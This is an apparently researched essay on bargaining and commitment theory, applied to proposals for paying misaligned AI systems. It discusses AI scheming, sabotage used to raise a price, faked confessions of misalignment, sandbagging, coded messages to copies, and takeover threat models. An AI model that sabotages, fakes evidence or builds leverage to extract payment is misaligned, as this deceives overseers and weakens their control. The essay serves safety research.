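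In principle, the payer can separate the two kinds of investment by asking whether the recipient would have made this one if it knew that no payment would ever come, but the answer can depend on how much the recipient holds. A recipient that holds 100 units builds 20 units of damage capacity only to collect a payment. A recipient that holds 20 units would build the same capacity even if the payer never paid anyone, to make itself not worth attacking. A payer that can see the capacity but not the holdings can't tell which recipient it faces, and both would describe the capacity as defensive.

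### Why a refusal is hard to believe

Once the fortifications exist, the payer is better off paying, whatever it announced beforehand. A recipient that foresees this will ignore the announcement and build the fortifications.

Governments have the same problem with hostage-takers. The United States has a policy of never negotiating with terrorists who hold hostages, on the reasoning that nobody will take hostages if they gain nothing by it. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, point out that terrorists kept taking hostages and that even the strongest supporters of refusing to negotiate broke their word. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

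Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, examined when a government would want to commit to refusing to pay. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and the terrorists then decide whether to attack. The government does not know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. If the hostages are valuable enough, it will regret its pledge.

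According to Sandler and Arce, the model shows that refusal works only under demanding conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge, the government must know what it would lose by keeping it, and security must be good enough to defeat the attacks. The terrorists must also gain only through concessions, whereas a fanatical group may value publicity or martyrdom. A paperclip maximiser values neither, so in this respect refusal suits it better than it suits a human group. But if the maximiser has an army, it can gain without any concession.

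One remedy is for the payer to make giving in worse for itself, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment. In the one-sided example, suppose the payer arranges to lose 10 units, on top of the price, if it pays. It would then pay at most 10 to avoid 20 units of damage. An equal split would give the recipient 5, which just covers the cost of its fortifications. With a slightly larger penalty, the recipient has no reason to build them, so the payer never suffers the penalty.

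A penalty that is too small makes matters worse. With a penalty of 6 units, the recipient still builds the same fortifications and collects 7. The payer loses 13 units in total, compared with 10 if it had not tried to bind itself.

### Racing to commit first

The recipient can also make a commitment. If it builds the fortifications and commits to accepting no less than 19 units before the payer has committed to refusing, the payer does better to hand over 19 units than to lose 20. Each side therefore wants to commit first.

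In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can end badly for agents that consider only the consequences of their choices and ignore how those choices arose. Such agents make threats whenever the victim seems likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe unless they worry enough about their reputations. When two of them play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

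"First" here depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent gives way only to commitments it knows about by then. In a related result, *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) shows that giving a second player the power to commit can undo a threat if that player commits first, but not if it commits last. A payer that becomes able to bind itself only after the recipient has done so may therefore gain nothing from that power.

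The pressure to be first also leads agents to commit before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

The two standards can be very close. In the earlier example with 100 units of land, where one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, the Nash solution gives that side about 60.9 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 60.7. If the stronger side has bound itself to the first figure and the weaker side to the second, they will fight for all the land even though the figures differ by less than a fifth of a unit.

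Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might ruin themselves in this way even if people rarely do. People can't make lifelong commitments at will, but an AI system might do so by altering its own code. It might also have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, and the argument is informal.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) proposes research on a partial remedy for clashes such as two AI systems each locking in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. The remedy is commitments that would change what happens in such a clash so that no side ends up worse off than it would have been without them. These might make a failed negotiation less destructive without settling who should get what.

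An agent could also choose its own commitment before studying its opponent, so that the opponent's commitments can't influence the choice. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first presented this as a solution for artificial superintelligence, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster. That would be enough in the land example, but not if both sides had demanded 60 per cent.

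The two sides could also agree on a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, during which each could withdraw a demand that clashed with the other's. But they might then compete over who has to withdraw.

### Commitments in a laboratory

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested what people do when they can make unbreakable commitments. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. A proposer offered the responder a share, and the responder accepted or rejected it. If the two failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing.

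In one version, neither player could commit in advance. In another, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen minimum, and the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer. In the last version, both players chose minimum shares at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds of a single version, with a new partner each round.

If players care only about money, the proposer should take everything when nobody can commit. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros they would get anyway. In the last version, the proposer gains nothing from committing, because it is safer to wait, see the responder's minimum and match it.

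The responders did use their power, but much less aggressively. Their minimum averaged about 6.4 euros, the most common choice was an equal split, and nobody demanded 10. By the end of the experiment, responders who could commit earned about 2.3 euros a round more than those who could not. Even so, the two sides earned about the same when only responders could commit, and proposers earned slightly more when both could.

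The version with simultaneous commitments is the closest to a commitment race, and its players reached agreement surprisingly often. Many proposers committed even though they had nothing to gain by it, which risked a clash. But by the later rounds, nearly all players in both roles were demanding 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached a deal. Agreement was about 26 percentage points more common than in the version without commitments.

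These students had an obvious number to settle on and many rounds to find it. Chlaß and Miettinen think they also cared about reciprocity and about leaving each other a fair range of choices. A paperclip maximiser in the responder's position would demand 10 euros. If it and a payer could each commit only once, they would have no practice rounds. "Half" could also mean half of the resources or half of the surplus. The students faced this ambiguity too, but they settled on 6 euros each, although an equal split of the surplus would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5.

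### Resisting extortion is not generosity

Some decision theories are meant to let an agent keep refusing to pay without an outside penalty for giving in. An agent following one considers which policy would serve it best, given that others may predict the policy before they act. It may refuse to pay even after the recipient has built the fortifications, because others have a reason to arm if they expect it to pay.

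A paperclip maximiser that refuses threats still cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, which requires the other side's behaviour to depend on whether it will cooperate. The reasoning behind its refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that two such agents would treat each other well, or that a sufficiently rational maximiser would leave humans a share.

Suppose the payer has locked up a paperclip maximiser and offers to release it in return for half of 100 units of resources. If the payer can tell whether the maximiser will keep its word, and releases it only if it will, the maximiser gets 50 units by being honest and nothing by being dishonest. If the payer releases it on a guess, and would guess the same about a cheat, the maximiser gets out either way, and receives 50 units by keeping the bargain or 100 by breaking it.

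The maximiser has a reason to be easy to understand if that is the only way to be released. It has an even stronger reason to seem honest while planning to cheat, so the payer would need to understand it well enough to rule out deception.

The same limit applies to the payer's refusal, which prevents arming only if the recipient can predict it and takes the prediction into account.

### Several recipients

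A payer with only one recipient can treat each demand as a separate problem. If others are watching, a payment to one may bring demands from the rest. Suppose ten recipients could build the fortifications from the one-sided example, one after another. The payer would give up 100 units by paying all of them. It would lose only 20 by refusing, if fighting the first convinced the other nine that it never pays. With two recipients, it would lose 20 units under either policy.

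One fight might not convince anyone, however. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the problem with a chain store that threatens a price war against any competitor that enters one of its markets. In the last market, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it does better to give in. Fighting in the second-last market therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain should give in there too. The same reasoning extends back to the first market, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

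In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved this "chain-store paradox". If competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by fighting early to seem like one that does. Giving in once would reveal that it doesn't and encourage all the other competitors to enter. This is the standard game-theoretic case against appeasement.

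Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, objects that the case for refusing to pay ignores the resources a fight uses up. In his model, a central power collects something from two weaker parties, which can each refuse in turn. The power may be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong power that fights recovers what it is owed, while a weak one recovers nothing. Fighting once also makes a second fight less productive.

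Suppose each challenger owes a strong power 15 units, each side loses 10 units in a fight, and the strong power would recover only 7.5 units in a second fight. The strong power would gain 5 units by fighting the first challenger but then lose 2.5 by fighting the second, so the second challenger knows it can safely refuse to pay.

If the power gives in to the first challenger, it can still profit from fighting the second. The second challenger would lose 25 units by refusing if the power is strong and nothing if it is weak, but would lose 15 by giving way. It therefore gives way if it thinks the power is at least 60 per cent likely to be strong. The power ends up with 15 units instead of 5. Even a strong power would give in to the first challenger here, so giving in doesn't show that the power is weak.

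Treisman also finds that a warlike second challenger can make it more sensible to appease the first, because the power then needs to save its resources more than it needs to protect its reputation. A concession over something minor, or to an opponent that would take a great many resources to fight, is weak evidence of how the power will act in different circumstances.

The result would fail if winning a fight made the power stronger, for instance by giving it the loser's factories, or if the first challenger wanted to destroy the power at once. A paperclip maximiser that eventually wants everything can still fit the model, as long as what it demands now is limited and does not greatly strengthen it for the next demand.

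Treisman gives the example of Britain, which gave way to the United States in disputes over Venezuela, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border between 1895 and the early 1900s. Britain needed its forces elsewhere, especially in South Africa and against France and Russia. France did not take the retreat over Venezuela as a sign that Britain would yield elsewhere. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

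Spain under Philip IV did the opposite in the seventeenth century, fighting repeatedly to protect its reputation. Its campaigns in Italy forced it to cut funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch then stepped up their attacks, and in 1628 they captured the Spanish treasure fleet. The two histories show that a state can make a concession without starting a cascade, and that fighting may fail to prevent one. Treisman doesn't present them as a test of the model, and two chosen cases could not test it.

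Treisman interprets British policy in the 1930s in a similar way. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, proposed spending less on defending the empire and more on an air force that could deter Hitler. He even suggested giving up the defence of the naval base at Singapore, but lost the argument. In December 1937 the military chiefs warned that they could not foresee being able to defend Britain's interests against Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time. On Treisman's account, Britain appeased Germany partly because it was trying to deter too many opponents at once, not only because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. The LessWrong sceptic's comparison between Hitler and a paperclip maximiser leaves out Italy and Japan.

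### When a delayed response shows strength

The chain-store argument and Treisman's reply both concern what a second challenger learns from the first dispute. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, consider a single challenger that can make a small attack followed by a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the consequences, and some of these will then stop of their own accord. Others will attack only if they expect to profit. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, and it incurs a penalty if it goes back on its word.

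If the defender doesn't need to prove its strength, it does best to leave the small attack unpunished and threaten a heavy punishment for the larger one. A challenger that attacks for profit plans to make both attacks, so it cares about the total punishment, not its timing. Waiting helps with challengers that attack for other reasons, because some may stop after the small attack. If half of them do, the defender has half as many to punish.

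The commitment works if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Challengers that attack for profit then stay away, and even a strong defender lets the first attack pass. This appeasement reflects a threat so believable that the defender doesn't need to demonstrate it.

If a weak defender would rather break its word than punish, the usual view of appeasement can be correct. A strong defender punishes the small attack to show its strength, and the challenger tries to withdraw, while a weak defender does nothing and suffers the larger attack. Punishing early helps here only because the original threat was not convincing enough to prevent the first attack.

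Levine and Ohanian use the model to reinterpret Chamberlain, who accepted Germany's annexation of part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 but declared war when it invaded Poland in 1939. They describe him as committed to punishing the second attack, but unlucky to face an opponent that no threat would stop. The interpretation fits the events, but it would be hard for any events to contradict it, because a challenger that stops after one attack is taken to have limited aims, and one that attacks again despite a firm commitment is taken to be impossible to deter. The model also leaves out any strength the challenger gains from the first concession.

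A paperclip maximiser belongs with the challengers that attack for profit. It has no limited grievance that a first concession might satisfy, so a payer that already knows its goal learns nothing about its aims by waiting. But it responds to incentives, which makes it easier to deter than the Hitler of this model. If it is certain that a larger second demand will bring a punishment greater than anything it could gain from both, it has no reason to make the first.

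## Offers to AI systems with different goals

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AI systems. It considers systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Much stronger ones would lose almost nothing by fighting, so they would have almost no reason to bargain with people.

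Goldstein thinks such a war would be unusually hard to avoid, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought one or knows how to convert an AI system's test scores into odds of victory. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 units and a fight would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. If the humans are sure they would win, they expect 80 from a fight. If the AI system thinks it has a 30 per cent chance, it expects 24. These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both.

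The commitment problem is the other main difficulty. AI systems improve quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may begin to improve themselves, so humans can't count on a bargain to last. Some of the things in dispute would also change the odds in a later conflict, like the mountain pass in the earlier example. A system will be stronger in the next negotiation if it wins the right to improve itself, and weaker if it accepts an off switch.

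Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast those capabilities grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people. People might also give them a territory, such as Antarctica. Only the limits on growth would restrict arming directly, and a territory might strengthen the systems that held it.

### Paying systems that are too weak to win

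In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed paying *misaligned* AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, describes what such a deal might look like with a schemer, a system that works against its developers while pretending to cooperate.

The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, because an AI system can't own property or enforce a contract itself. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, give honest advice and not try to take over. Most of the money would stay invested until the developer could judge whether the system had kept its word. The system could then spend it on anything harmless.

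Redwood Research aims these deals at systems with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A stronger system that always wants more resources would ignore any modest offer and try to take over. Research notes posted on LessWrong in 2025 illustrate how much humans would have to offer such a system. Suppose humans sincerely offer half of all future resources but have only a 50 per cent chance of keeping the promise, and the system halves the offer's value again because it can't trust what it sees. The offer is then worth about an eighth of all future resources to the system, so it might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, but not one with a much higher chance.

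A weak system may accept far less because its alternatives are poor. It can expect its developers to replace it with a more capable system, which may not share its goals. It could help that later system take over and hope for a reward, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful. But the later system doesn't exist yet and can't promise anything, while humans can at least discuss terms.

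In this invented example, the value of an early system's help largely determines how much it receives. Suppose control of the future is worth 100 units to each side. The early system has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control, a later system with different goals has a 39 per cent chance, and humans have the remaining 60 per cent. With the early system's help, humans could cut the later system's chance to 19 per cent. The humans and the early system would then have an expected 81 units between them instead of 61. If they split the gain equally, the early system gets 11 units and the humans get 70.

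Most of that price is for help, but each percentage point of power still adds twice as much to it as when the recipient chose between an army and fortifications. The early system's price would rise by one unit for each percentage point it took from the humans' chance and added to its own, and by half a unit for each further point it took off the later system's chance. The advantage of dealing with weak systems is presumably that they have few ways to become more powerful.

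But they may be able to do damage. Suppose the early system's sabotage raises the later system's chance from 39 to 49 per cent, again at the humans' expense, and a deal would still bring it down to 19. The gain from a deal is now 30 units, so the early system gets 16 instead of 11. A system that expected such an offer would therefore have a reason to begin sabotaging. This is an inference from the bargaining model and not part of the proposal, but Redwood Research does want to buy an end to sabotage, among other things.

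Competition among AI systems could hold the price down. Redwood Research points out that the most humans should pay a system depends on how much it can reduce the danger from later systems and on whether humans could make a deal with another system instead.

There may also be little time to make such deals. According to an April 2026 LessWrong post on the obstacles to them, AI systems that improve very fast may go almost directly from being too weak to need paying to being too strong to pay off. A company also has no authority to promise a share of humanity's distant future, which might be the only thing a strong system wants.

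### What the payment depends on

The LessWrong notes compare several ways of paying. They rate payment for labour lowest, because most of the benefit would come from a few pieces of information, such as whether the system is misaligned. Negotiated payment looks better, but a system may already reveal its misalignment by opening negotiations. The notes therefore also recommend making some promises in advance.

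One such promise is to pay for results. For instance, a company might let a system spend $1 billion in return for convincing evidence that it is misaligned, provided the spending did not make a takeover more likely. Another is a "no regret" promise, under which the company repays any system that helps it, and pays enough that the system is glad it helped.

The no-regret promise comes closest to the problem the LessWrong sceptic raised in 2017, because it pays a system according to what it gave up. A ruthless paperclip maximiser gives up a chance to seize everything, while a staple maximiser with scruples about hurting people gives up much less and so would be paid less for the same help. The notes acknowledge that this is unfair and warn that systems might even make their goals more aggressive to be paid more. A staple maximiser that dropped its scruples would still want staples, and the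 larger payment would get it more of them. The notes suggest that future technology could probably detect such changes, so the rules could exclude them.

Paying a share of the value a system adds avoids this, but the company then has to choose a baseline for the system's work, which the notes leave open. Suppose honest work is worth 10 units and sabotaged work 2, and the company pays a quarter of the value added.

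| The company compares the work with | Payment to a system that was always honest | Payment to a saboteur that becomes honest |
|---|---|---|
| What the same system would have done without a deal | 0 | 2 |
| What an honest replacement would have done | 0 | 0 |
| No work at all | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first comparison rewards only systems that have been sabotaging their work. The second gives a saboteur no reason to stop. The third encourages saboteurs to stop without encouraging honest systems to start sabotaging, but the company has to pay every honest system too. Paying them may be less wasteful than it looks, because a system that shares human goals would probably spend the money on things people value.

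The 2026 post considers how mutual distrust affects the price. Suppose a system would accept $90 for its help and the humans would pay up to $100. If each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, the system wants at least $180 and the humans will offer at most $50, so they can't agree. If the system would have accepted $10, they could still agree on any price between $20 and $50.

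The least a system will accept depends on its goals and on its best alternative to a deal, which depends on its power. In this example, a system that became strong enough to insist on more than $25 would rule out any deal. Mutual distrust can therefore limit how far a system can raise its price, but if it demands more, the humans get no help.

### Pretended misalignment

Rewarding an AI system for evidence of misalignment gives it a reason to create that evidence. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a hypothetical developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. A system might conclude that it should scheme, avoid being caught and keep the evidence to sell later.

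A system could also confess to scheming it never did. Redwood Research expects that some systems trained on news of earlier deals will come forward with nothing to offer. Some may not have been sabotaging anything, and others may be playing the part of an AI with a grievance. Redwood proposes rewarding only systems that were scheming and can help. This would discourage false confessions if developers could tell them from real ones, but it would also make scheming a condition of the reward. Redwood leaves open the possibility of deals with a wider range of systems, partly to set a good precedent. Such deals would presumably also reduce the reward for having schemed.

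Some evidence is harder to fake than the rest. The 2026 post points out that a system proves little by announcing that it was planning to take over. If it suddenly performs far better on a task than it ever has before, it has shown that it was holding back, because it can't fake an ability it lacks. But if it produces a coded message that makes other copies of itself misbehave, the message could be part of a real takeover plan or a trick to get paid.

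The post also suggests paying in proportion to the effect of the evidence, for example 1 per cent of any extra investment in AI safety that results from it. This would presumably give the system an incentive to make its evidence as alarming as possible, whether or not it was representative.

The risks of confessing might discourage some false claims. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that even a deal that goes roughly to plan could leave the AI system worse off, because its developers may then modify it or decide not to release it. Redwood Research adds that a system risks more than the humans do just by negotiating, because they will remember what it revealed, while by default it will forget the conversation.

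To address this fear, the 2026 post suggests that developers could tell every system to negotiate as if it were misaligned, even if it isn't. A misaligned system could then discuss terms and would reveal its misalignment only by accepting a deal.

There is little evidence yet of how AI systems respond to such offers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would stop deceiving them if it could object to tasks it disliked. They sometimes added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models. This suggests that a hearing may sometimes work as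 well as a payment. The model had no way to raise its price, so the experiment did not test whether it would try.

### Systems that want little

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AI systems to treat money and other resources as having quickly diminishing value, so that the systems are cheap to pay. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, it would also prefer a small, reliable wage to a risky rebellion.

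In the main example, the value a system places on w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Each extra dollar is worth about 1 per cent less to the system than the one before, and no amount of money can bring the total above 1. Suppose a rebellion has an even chance of success. Success would bring the system almost unlimited wealth, worth 1, and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay it x dollars for cooperating, it cooperates when

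0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires about $394, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system values money a year from now about 10 per cent less than money today.

In the same position, a paperclip maximiser that values every unit of resources equally would want more than half the universe. Humans might be unwilling to give up that much, and the system might not believe them if they offered it. If the system did receive that much, it might soon be able to take the rest.

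The same formula shows how much each system could gain by becoming more powerful. The table assumes that both systems think humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their promise.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Least the risk-averse system accepts | Least the paperclip maximiser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12 | 11% of the universe |
| 50% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 80% | $220 | 89% of the universe |
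| 89% | $450 | 99% of the universe |
| More than 90% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

If the paperclip maximiser raised its chance of success from 10 to 80 per cent, it could demand another 78 per cent of the universe. The same increase would let the risk-averse system demand only another $208, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on weapons.

A system with more bargaining power could get more than the minimum, but not much more. Suppose a successful rebellion would cost humans $200 trillion, a failed one would cost them nothing, and each side is certain the other will keep a deal. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the risk-averse system would get about $2,800 if its rebellion had a 50 per cent chance of success and about $3,050 if it had a 90 per cent chance. Money beyond a few thousand dollars is worth almost nothing to the system, so it has little reason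 to hold out for more.

The two systems differ in how they value quantity. As Forethought points out, a risk-averse system might also care only about paperclips. It would just care much less about the millionth than about the first.

A risk-averse system would also charge less for help that weakens it. Suppose a piece of research would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral system would require almost 2 per cent of the universe to do the work, while the risk-averse one would require $1.99. Rivals would also find it hard to outbid the developer, because the risk-averse system prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe. An outsider it trusts less therefore can't make up for the lower trust by offering more.

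Developers would not have to get the system's caution exactly right. If extra money lost its value to the system 10,000 times more slowly, the necessary payment would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a very capable system might easily earn. But an overly cautious system might steal $10 when it was almost certain to get away with it, rather than work for a larger but less certain wage. Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how cautious or trusting the system is.

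The proposal fails if a system is more confident of winning than of being paid. It also depends on training the system to be cautious, which may not work. A system with large ambitions could pretend to be cautious during training, and one that is cautious about small sums might not be cautious about taking over the world. In Forethought's first experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to extremely high ones. The experiments did not use real opportunities for a takeover, which developers can't safely offer as a test.

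### Satisfying cheap preferences

Some misaligned systems may already want things that are easy to provide. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 gives the example of a system that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Its developer could give it nearly the highest score on every task unless the system was caught undermining human control, and could add a small bonus for good work. The essay compares such wants to hunger, which is harmless when people can get food honestly but may lead them to steal when they can't.

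This payment does not rise with the system's power, and the system doesn't have to confess to anything to receive it. A system with no other unwanted goals would rebel only if it were more confident of success than of continued payment.

Another serious drawback, according to the essay, is that satisfying a system's desire for high scores gives any desire it has for power more influence over what it does. A system whose motives were nine tenths score-seeking and one tenth ambition might then behave almost as if it were wholly ambitious, although it would still be afraid of losing its scores. It might also work less hard. The 2026 LessWrong post adds that developers who give a system what it wants unconditionally have less left to offer it in a deal.

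Developers would also have to find out how much is enough. The essay suggests offering a system real choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better. It seems to follow that a system that understood the purpose could choose the gamble to appear harder to satisfy, and so get a larger offer without becoming any stronger. The essay reports a very small trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given such a choice. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a charitable donation in one attempt and declined to choose in the other, so it did not try to get a larger offer.

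### The blackmail objection

One LessWrong commenter objected that research on deals makes credible blackmail more likely and does more harm than good. The commenter argued that if leading researchers come to believe they owe something to AI systems, a system has another way to manipulate them. The commenter also argued that if safety depends on bribing an AI system for a few years, something has already gone badly wrong.

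Another participant agreed that it had, and saw deals as damage control. This participant wanted promises to affect mainly what humans do in the distant future, once they are safe, so that a payment could not help a system take over now. A further reply compared deals to a safety valve. A system with no other options may do something drastic, but it may accept a deal instead if it can rely on the promise.

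The critic also feared that if bargaining became normal, individual researchers would start to negotiate on their own. The participant who had defended deals as damage control found this persuasive and now thought it much more plausible that deals would do net harm, but still favoured them on balance. The critic also worried that people would feel most indebted to whichever systems were best at arguing that they deserved something in return, which would reward persuasion much as other offers reward arming.

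The possible benefits are uncertain as well. The LessWrong notes roughly estimate that if a leading AI company promised a tenth of its shares for payments to AI systems, the chance of an AI takeover might fall by about 0.1 percentage points, from around 20 per cent. The notes warn against taking these figures at face value, and the estimate leaves out the costs of keeping such promises. The benefit is also small enough that even a slight increase in blackmail could cancel it.

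None of the replies explains how to stop a system from making threats to get paid. Refusing threats might help, but developers would have to distinguish them from offers of help. Redwood Research's list of things to buy includes both information about security flaws and a promise not to attempt a takeover. A system that reports a flaw is offering help, while one that asks for money not to exploit it is making a threat. A developer could pay a fixed sum for every report, however much damage the flaw might do, so that a system would gain nothing by looking for more destructive ones. But the system would then have less reason to report the flaws that were most useful to it.
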